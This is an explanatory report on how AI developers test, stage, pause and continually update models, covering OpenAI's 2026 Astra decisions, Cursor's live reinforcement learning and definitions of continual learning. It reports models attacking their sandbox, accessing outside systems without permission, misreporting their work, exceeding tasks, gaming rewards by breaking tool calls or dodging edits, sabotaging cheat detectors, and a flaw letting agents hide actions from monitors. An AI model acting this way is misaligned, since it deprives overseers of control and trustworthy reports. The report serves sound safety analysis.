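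Developers first compare the new checkpoint with the current version on the target skill, old skills and safety. For the numerical method, tests of the target skill would use systems of equations not used in training, including some that only the standard routine can solve. Safety tests would check whether the model refuses harmful requests, reports its actions truthfully and stays within the task its user set.

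The comparison needs a sensible baseline, usually the version that users have now. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main one, since no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. (A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a company publishes with a model.)

Some tests replay real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of the programming agent Codex to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

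Regression tests check that old faults have not come back. When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, the company adds it to a collection and tries it on every later version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such tests for Astra, along with a new round of attacks. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for computer crime, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

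A checkpoint that passes testing can be released to a few people at a time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. For Astra, OpenAI also ran an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use.

Employees can find faults that the tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that no existing test covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

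A trial with outside users comes next, and a larger trial is more likely to expose rare failures. If the update gives dangerous advice about bridges in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a reply, while a trial of 50,000 has a 99 per cent chance. Someone also has to recognise the reply as dangerous. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its trial because users liked the flattery.

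Companies can release a model in stages by capability as well as by number of users. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, and later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Throughout a release, a company needs the old weights, the old system prompt and enough computing power to switch everybody back. OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o, even though it still had the old version.

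### Telling a regression from noise

Suppose the current model answers 800 of 1,000 programming questions correctly and the update answers 775. Judged by the totals alone, this drop of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance, so the tester counts the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| | Update right | Update wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 735 | 65 |
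| Current model wrong | 40 | 160 |

The 895 questions on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. Of the other 105, the update lost 65 and won 40. With b losses, c wins and n questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here comes to 2.0 points. The true drop therefore probably lies between 0.5 and 4.5 points. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2 per cent of the time, so the regression is probably real.

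That conclusion assumes that this was the only test. A company that runs 40 independent tests on two equally good models has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one apparent regression of this strength. When a score looks suspicious, it makes sense to repeat the comparison on new questions, since a chance result will seldom recur. Detecting small losses requires much larger tests. If the models' results differ on 10 per cent of questions, the tester needs about 7,800 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point drop.

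Even a perfect test score can't rule out rare but serious failures. If a model never fails in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1 per cent after 300 runs. OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the security system around it instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The improvement is far too large to be noise, but it was measured only in that situation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack, also in simulation.

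### Why harmless training calls for new safety tests

Skipping the safety tests to save time is risky even when an update only teaches mathematics, because training on harmless material can make a model less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with clearly harmful content rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Llama's rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. When the researchers deliberately tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of its refusals.

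Those models are old, and refusing is only one part of safe behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance recommending that AI rule over people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code to use in a class. The first model seems to have learned not only how to write insecure code but also something about the sort of assistant that would hide its flaws.

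Many companies train with faulty graders, though few would train on deliberately faulty code. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of such graders in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL in real Anthropic environments that allowed those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other situations, and in 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. After ordinary safety training, it behaved well in chat but still behaved badly in tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour.

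The documents made cheating more likely, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens in practice. It is still useful for deciding what to test, because a company that checked only the model's chat replies could miss the consequences if the model learned to pass the numerical tasks by altering the clock.

Safety scores have also changed between recent releases. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models became easier to jailbreak and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A commercial update changes so many things that nobody outside the company can tell which training caused these declines. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results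 harder to trust because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

### The August 2026 pause

Developers who rely on testing before release assume that a model can do little harm until then. OpenAI dropped that assumption in 2026, after its agents accessed outside systems without permission during training and testing.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some small experiments.

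Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the best-known incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, but in its own announcement it gave that incident as one of two reasons. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. At that level a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

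OpenAI used the time to put stronger barriers around programs that models write, cut riskier work off from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it covers. Updates in particular need this extra computing, because the rule applies to all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol.

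Two weeks is a little over a quarter of the 51 days that Sullivan found between OpenAI's flagships in the second half of the year, so the pause was a real but modest delay. OpenAI alone decided when its new safeguards were good enough to end it, and later outside work gives some reason for caution about that judgement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

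### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had already trained and that was due in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. The model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

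The update also made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. Scoring a model on finished tasks could easily favor persistence over staying within its permissions, because an agent that stops to ask for permission may finish fewer tasks. OpenAI has not confirmed that this was the cause. In an average of the results, the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss of honesty.

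Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning. If so, the company rejected that version without discarding most of the work that went into it.

A separate pause overlapped with this decision. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another incident on September 20, which involved a different model. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 with no live internet access.

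OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped 6.1. According to its system card, 6.2 performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, apart from the omitted obstacles. OpenAI had cited the way 6.1 communicated about its work as a reason for holding it back, but a milder fault of a similar kind evidently did not block 6.2. That may be reasonable, but OpenAI still decides how serious a fault must be to block a release.

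OpenAI has meanwhile made its process more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. A safety case, which is also used in aviation, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this requirement an aspiration for now. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see some unreleased models and METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run. California sued OpenAI the same month, alleging a loss of control over its models.

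### When an update triggers new duties

Even when a company sees no need for new tests or reports, laws and published safety policies can require them when it updates a model, though they differ on which changes count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations as a standard part of company policies, which may call for tests during training and before and after deployment.

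| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | Publish a transparency report by the time of deployment |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models, for changes by another company | Duties apply since August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Using compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model" | Take on a provider's duties for the modification |
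| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 version; OpenAI applied the framework to Astra in September 2026 | Reaching the High or Critical level | High: sufficient safeguards before deployment. Critical: during development too |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Rewritten in February 2026 | A model significantly more capable than those in the last risk report | Explain how the model changes the risk analysis; new risk reports every three to six months |
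| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 version | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Assess the risks again |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and later fine-tuning and RL count towards the total. A series of updates can therefore bring a model under the law even if its pretraining did not. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they decide whether a change qualifies. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside the Preparedness Framework, to meet this law and the EU's rules.

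Under the EU guidelines, a model remains the same model when its own developer trains it further, before or after release, and the provider's duties continue for each version. If OpenAI did build everything from o1 to the earlier GPT-5 versions on one pretrained base, the guidelines would count them all as one model. The EU's code of practice also requires developers of the most capable models to keep their safety reports current. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports need updating, and to revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities.

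The one-third test applies when a company trains a model that another company built. Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, would meet it if its own training used more than a third of the computing used to train Kimi K2.5. The test is easy to apply but a poor measure of risk, because a small amount of training can change a model's character. Betley and colleagues did this to GPT-4o with 6,000 examples, a tiny fraction of its original training.

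Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but they can miss a change in behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra's known problem was how it used its abilities, so a rule based only on whether a model has become more capable would not have caught it. The numerical method alone would probably trigger none of the rules in the table, but a broad update might trigger at least one. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at its High level for AI self-improvement.

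The company policies are also easier to change than the laws. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise when it rewrote its policy in February (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### What a version name refers to

Anyone who tests a model from outside the company needs to know which checkpoint they are testing. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed identifiers with OpenAI's capability names. Anthropic documents its fixed identifiers as frozen copies, so a program that calls Claude Opus 4.8 by its identifier will not silently switch to a successor. OpenAI's names Sol, Terra and Luna stand for levels of capability, and the checkpoint behind such a name can change. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026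 updates to the system cards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but neither name has a new version number.

A fixed model name lets an outside tester repeat an experiment months later and lets a customer compare the old model with its successor before switching. Neither is possible once the company retires the model. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice and retired Opus 4.1 less than a year after its release, so researchers may be unable to check a published result. The software around the weights can also change while the name stays the same. OpenAI, for example, reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight by changing only its system prompt.

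If a model's name can be reassigned to a new version, a published score may describe a version that the name no longer refers to. If a tester measures how Sol handles the numerical method in September and again in November, a difference could come from a new checkpoint, changed safeguards or chance. The tester should record the date and the most specific identifier available, and ask the same questions at regular intervals. Each question needs several attempts because a model's answers vary. Testers used to reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, but Anthropic's models since Opus 4.7 accept only the default value.

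Moving names, which a company can reassign to newer checkpoints, suit customers who want improvements without changing their own software. They work badly for safety research, because an outside evaluation may take weeks and the company can replace the checkpoint before it finishes. If a company releases several checkpoints a day, an outsider can hardly finish testing one before the next replaces it.

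## Learning from users within hours

Cursor has released new model checkpoints several times a day, the fastest cycle that any company has described in detail. It trains its models on what programmers do with the models' output, so this part of the training needs no simulated tasks or paid raters. The company first used the method on a small model that suggests code and later on Composer, its programming agent.

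### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code. When the model is confident enough, its suggestion appears, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

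Bad suggestions interrupt people, so a coding assistant sometimes has to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead used RL to teach the Tab model itself when to suggest nothing.

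In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.15 | Show it |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |

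The model therefore gets the most reward on average by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted. Rewards of +0.6 and −0.4 would move the threshold to 40 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The training method, a policy gradient, works only with suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect their reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025.

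The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If both percentages are relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) with fewer interruptions. These are Cursor's own figures, and the company doesn't say whether anything else differed between the two models.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

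Composer carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its live training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. They argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real use avoids the errors of a simulated user.

Each cycle starts with a checkpoint that Cursor serves through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Before deploying the new checkpoint, Cursor tests it for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data stays on-policy or nearly so, which also helps limit forgetting.

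Cursor reports that in A/B tests with Composer 1.5, edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13 per cent less often, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. The company does not give margins of error, numbers of users or starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a starting rate of 10 per cent for dissatisfied replies would have fallen to about 9.7 per cent.

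Changes this small are hard to detect. If users keep 80 per cent of the old model's edits, a gain of 2.28 per cent would raise that to 81.8 per cent, and a tester would need about 7,300 edits from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one five-hour update contributed a tenth of the gain, the tester would need about 750,000 from each. Only a company whose model is used very heavily can therefore learn much from a few hours of user reactions.

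Live training is also less efficient than practice on simulated tasks. A user's request normally gets only one attempt, so GRPO has no other attempts to compare it with. A live system has to compare users' reactions across different requests instead, and a rejected answer to a hard request may be better than an accepted answer to an easy one. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal noisy and say progress takes large batches.

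Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia Capital that training chips stand idle for long periods while the company waits for live data. He also said that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and it therefore gets no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of the infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top". Cursor attributes the gains of the later Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex generated tasks and new learning methods.

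### Two faults in the reward

Composer's live training twice produced behaviour that earned a better reward without helping the user. In the first case, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, which are faulty requests to read a file or run a command. Because these examples had no effect on training, Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task.

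For example, suppose a successful task earns +1 and a failed one −1. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. Cursor would discard a broken call, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so breaking the call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50 per cent. Cursor Tab's model had usefully learned restraint from a reward of zero for showing nothing, but Composer learned to avoid difficult work from the same kind of incentive. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

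The second fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too often. The share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward until the share was stable, though it has not published the new formula.

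Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a greater risk in live training, because any part of the system that collects and scores reactions may have a loophole. They also argue that it is harder to get away with, since real users want working code and will object if they don't get it. Users do notice a broken tool call at once, but they are less likely to object to faults they like or can't see. They responded well to the flattering GPT-4o update, and a programmer may keep code with a hidden error for years.

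### What users' reactions can teach

Suppose Composer has never learned about the new numerical method, and an engineer asks it to solve the equations for a bridge. It writes a correct program using the standard routine. The engineer has not heard of the method either and keeps the program, so live training makes Composer more likely to use the standard routine next time. Repeating this cycle would never introduce the new method and might entrench the outdated choice.

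Users' reactions become useful once earlier training has taught the model the method. Some of the programs it writes will then use the method, and engineers will keep the ones that save time. If they notice that a program loses accuracy because the equations nearly repeat one another, they will undo it. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Dzhulgakov similarly says that mid-training and supervised fine-tuning give a model new knowledge, while RL sharpens its behaviour. Cassano says that Cursor tries to give the model new information about the world before it goes live.

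If an engineer replaces the model's standard routine with a new method, a reward records only that the model's code was unwanted, while the replacement code contains the method itself. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model at Tencent on such replacements. Their system records the code immediately before and after each suggestion, then tracks the programmer's edits until they move to another file or change the surrounding code. A second model trims the code that now sits between the two recorded sections to the length of a single suggestion, and the result becomes the training target.

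Programmers accepted 25.7 per cent of suggestions before this training and 35.7 per cent after it. Acceptance also improved among users outside the company, which suggests the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own developers. However, this is also a company's own figure, and we can't tell from the acceptance rate how much of the gain came from knowledge the model had lacked. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as verified truth because the programmer is responsible for it, but programmers make mistakes, and training on their code would teach the model those mistakes too.

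Written replies can also contain facts. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a form of self-distillation that compares the model's original answer with what it would have answered after seeing the user's next message. Training this way on real conversations from the WildChat collection improved instruction-following on standard tests without weakening other abilities. In principle, an engineer could pass a new finding to the model the same way, by replying "there is a faster method for this" and attaching the paper that describes it.

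The training program would still have to work out where the lesson applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply may call for several changes, each under different conditions, or may not justify any lasting change. For example, "Use the new method" might be excellent advice for the engineer with 200,000 equations but wrong for the next user, who has only fifty.

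### Other companies' use of live data

Training the next model on user data is slower than live training but better documented. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.7 both used data from users, but neither involved a new checkpoint every few hours. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work for a competing provider, wrote that most other providers relied on fixed data or paid labellers and released a model every few months.

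Cursor's own data now also reaches models by the slower route. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to tbreak, a technology site. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data for that model, a joint project with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers and agents work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on model-generated examples and on RL tasks in several fields, but does not mention live updates from users. For Grok 4.7, Cursor reports a longer RL run with more weight on tasks that take many hours.

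Claims of faster learning at xAI, the developer of Grok now called SpaceXAI, are unconfirmed. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* reports that Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to Grok 4.20 in March 2026, and Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and checking the result in A/B tests. Both accounts rely heavily on Musk's public statements. Even if new versions did appear weekly, they could have come from an ordinary RL run that made little use of users' reactions.

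### Whether companies waste what users reveal

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies throw away their most valuable data. He estimates that running models for users takes 30 to 50 per cent of a company's computing but does almost nothing to improve the models. A company has to see a model in use to find out what people want from it, how their organisations really work and which mistakes the model tends to make. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom exercises but has never been allowed to take an internship.

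Cursor's results support part of this argument, since reactions from real programmers did improve its models. But Cursor is unusually well placed because its editor can observe whether a change stays in the code. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a company's training servers usually can't reach the places where its models work, and that people and software there respond with text, rarely with a score. If an engineer copies a program out of a chat window and runs it elsewhere, the company may never learn whether it worked.

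### When users misjudge the result

Users' reactions can also mislead a model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, such as buying a product in a simulated shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight training adjusted a small set of LoRA weights. Kongsilp ran 127 such runs, or "lives", the longest lasting a year.

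When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp therefore built a separate model to read users' reactions. One version counted polite thanks after a failure as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. Their performance then declined because there were too few lessons, though most were still correct.

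In a customer service test, users could not see whether the model had completed their request, so reading their reactions correctly was not enough. Of the attempts the model learned from, 80 per cent were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Across 97 two-week runs of the simulated shop, the final result tended to be worse when failures made up a larger share of those attempts (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a worse result).

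These models were tiny and the users were simulated, so the failure rates may not apply to a commercial system. But users of a commercial system still can't react to flaws they haven't noticed. An engineer who thanks Composer for a fast program may not know that it loses accuracy on the equations for this particular bridge.

Delayed feedback can make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback only once every few hours or less often. Each reaction should then be more informative, because the user will be judging finished work. Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle again as tasks grow. If an inspector found the error in the bridge calculation three months later, a company on a five-hour cycle could have replaced the checkpoint more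 than 400 times by then. The correction would still be useful as an example or a new test, but it would no longer be on-policy data.

### Consent and manipulation

A company may also lack permission to learn from its users. More than half of Cursor's users have privacy mode enabled, according to the company's security page as quoted in a thread on its forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. Under the older form of that mode, Cursor promises never to store or train on a user's code. If that proportion still holds, live training uses data from less than half of the users, and probably includes too little of the work at firms with sensitive code.

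Patel expects companies to press customers for access to their work. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he suggested that companies might offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, or withhold their best models from those who refuse. Users also have to trust the software to send only what they agreed to share. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that Grok's command-line tool copied users' whole codebases to cloud storage and sent unencrypted files that can hold passwords and access keys. The report doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the files.

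Some users who allow training may have bad intentions. Patel asks how a company that combines lessons from many users would stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Cursor Tab's simplified reward gives a rough idea of the effort needed. Suppose real programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 20 per cent of the time, so the model learns not to show it. If fake accounts that always accept supplied one in sixteen reactions, the overall acceptance rate would reach 25 per cent, and any higher rate would teach the model to show the suggestion. An attacker might need few accounts to affect suggestions that involve a rarely used software library. A company can look for suspicious accounts and limit each one's influence, but tests of general programming skill would probably miss the change.

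Training data can also contaminate the tests. Cursor admits that it accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of its own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, one of the tests that Composer's checkpoints had to pass. If models change every day, Patel would replace the single safety check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. These would catch slow drift, but a harmful checkpoint could serve users for weeks before the next inspection, so every update would still need automatic tests.

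In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that people should want such systems. He compares them to the feeds of apps like TikTok, which already learn by trial and error what holds each person's attention. A chatbot would combine a stronger form of this optimisation with private conversation. If training rewards the model for users' reactions, it may learn to change what users want where that is easier than serving them better.

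Cursor's published results show no sign of this. Programming offers some protection because the code has to run, but personal advice has no comparable check. Lambert would rather have chatbots keep notes on past corrections, or wait for small models that can learn on users' own devices. Either approach would keep a company from optimising one central model for everyone's reactions. Notes carry some risk too, since ChatGPT's memory sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse.

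## Whether successive updates count as continual learning

Cursor updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, several times a day based on what programmers did with the code it wrote, but the model stays fixed between updates. Researchers roughly agree that continual learning means lasting learning from new experience. They disagree about whether the term covers Cursor's frequent updates, ordinary updates every few months, or a model whose weights never change but which keeps notes, so they also disagree about how much of the problem remains to be solved.

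### What the definitions require

In older research on neural networks, continual learning meant training a network on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. The network did not have to be in use while it was being trained. By that definition, a company that taught its model the numerical method in July and new tax rules in October would have succeeded if the model could still use both in November.

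Under a newer definition, a system is a continual learner if it undergoes lasting changes while people are using it, whether to its weights, its stored notes, its tools or the program around it. Better learners change more often, get more from each experience and keep more of their old abilities. A lesson has to last only as long as it is useful, so a context window that could hold several months of work on one project might be enough, even if the company deleted it afterwards. A model that writes its own note after a few failures also counts as a better learner than one whose user has to write it, because users have little time to do so.

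Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, distinguishes frequent releases from learning through use. A company can take a checkpoint from the middle of a long RL run, train it on preferences and safety, and release it while the run continues. Lambert predicted in 2025 that such updates would "feel like continual learning" and become normal across the industry for a few years. He reserves the term for models that companies keep updating based on use. The full version, as he describes it, is a model that detects its own failures and changes its weights in response. He expected that to require a scientific breakthrough that nobody could schedule.

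The short essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a hypothetical case closer to Lambert's standard, in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from its programming agent, Claude Code, and trains a new model on them every month. The essay argues that this would improve the model's "world model", its general understanding of how things work, but not its "world state", its knowledge of what is happening in the current job. The model might learn which equations suit the numerical method, but not that one engineering team rejected the method last Tuesday because two supports in their bridge produced nearly identical equations. People keep both kinds of knowledge, and the essay calls monthly training a "bandaid". However, it offers no experiment and does not consider combining monthly training with notes, which could carry some of the state from one session to the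 next.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a stricter standard. He told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and retain what it learns without overwriting old memories. Others reserve the term "continual learning" for learning that builds entirely new ways of understanding a field.

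### A line of models as the learner

These definitions apply to a single system, but one could also treat a whole line of models as the learner. The researcher Jan Kulveit has suggested several ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, one of which includes successive models that keep a continuous character, such as the versions of Claude. Such a line learns slowly, in a large step at each release.

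ChatGPT, for example, started to flatter people in April 2025, stopped within days, and flattered less than before by August. OpenAI's staff made the corrections, though in a person the same changes would look like learning from a mistake.

Supporters of this view reply that the staff are part of the learning system. This is consistent, but it makes the definition so broad that a line of cars would count as learning from accidents when engineers redesign the brakes. The view describes well how a product improves over the years, but it does not distinguish a system that learns from one that its makers improve.

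### Three cases compared

The table applies each definition to the three disputed cases.

| What counts as continual learning | Update every few months | Cursor's five-hour cycle | Fixed model with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks without loss of old ones | Yes, if the old abilities survive | Yes, if the old abilities survive | Weights are safe, but notes can be lost |
| Lasting changes while in use | Only if the whole service is the learner | Yes | Yes |
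| Weights that change because of use | Partly, if user data went into the training | Yes | No, though notes are a useful substitute |
| Better general understanding and a record of the current job | General understanding only | General understanding only | Some of the record only |
| A system that finds its own data and problems | No | No | No |
| A line of models that improves | Yes | Yes | Only if later versions build on the notes |

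Cursor's "yes" for lasting changes while in use is debatable, because Cursor replaces one fixed checkpoint with another, just as other companies do in their slower updates. If a replacement every five hours counts as changing the system while people are using it, so does one every twelve weeks, though about 400 times less often. A better way to distinguish Cursor's updates from the slower ones is by where the training material comes from. Cursor's live rewards come from programmers' reactions, whereas specialists and contractors build many of the tasks for a large update. Even this is a difference of degree, since OpenAI also used people's ratings to train GPT-4o.

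Suppose an engineer tells a model on Monday that the new method gives a wrong answer for her bridge. A model with memory can save a note about this and use it on Tuesday, but by default the note helps nobody else. In Cursor's cycle, her decision to undo the code becomes part of a large batch of user reactions used for training. Within hours, Composer may become slightly less likely to use the method for any user with similar equations, but it won't have learned anything about her bridge. A company that updates its models more slowly might need months, but a specialist could turn this failure into a hundred training tasks and teach the model properly when to avoid the method.

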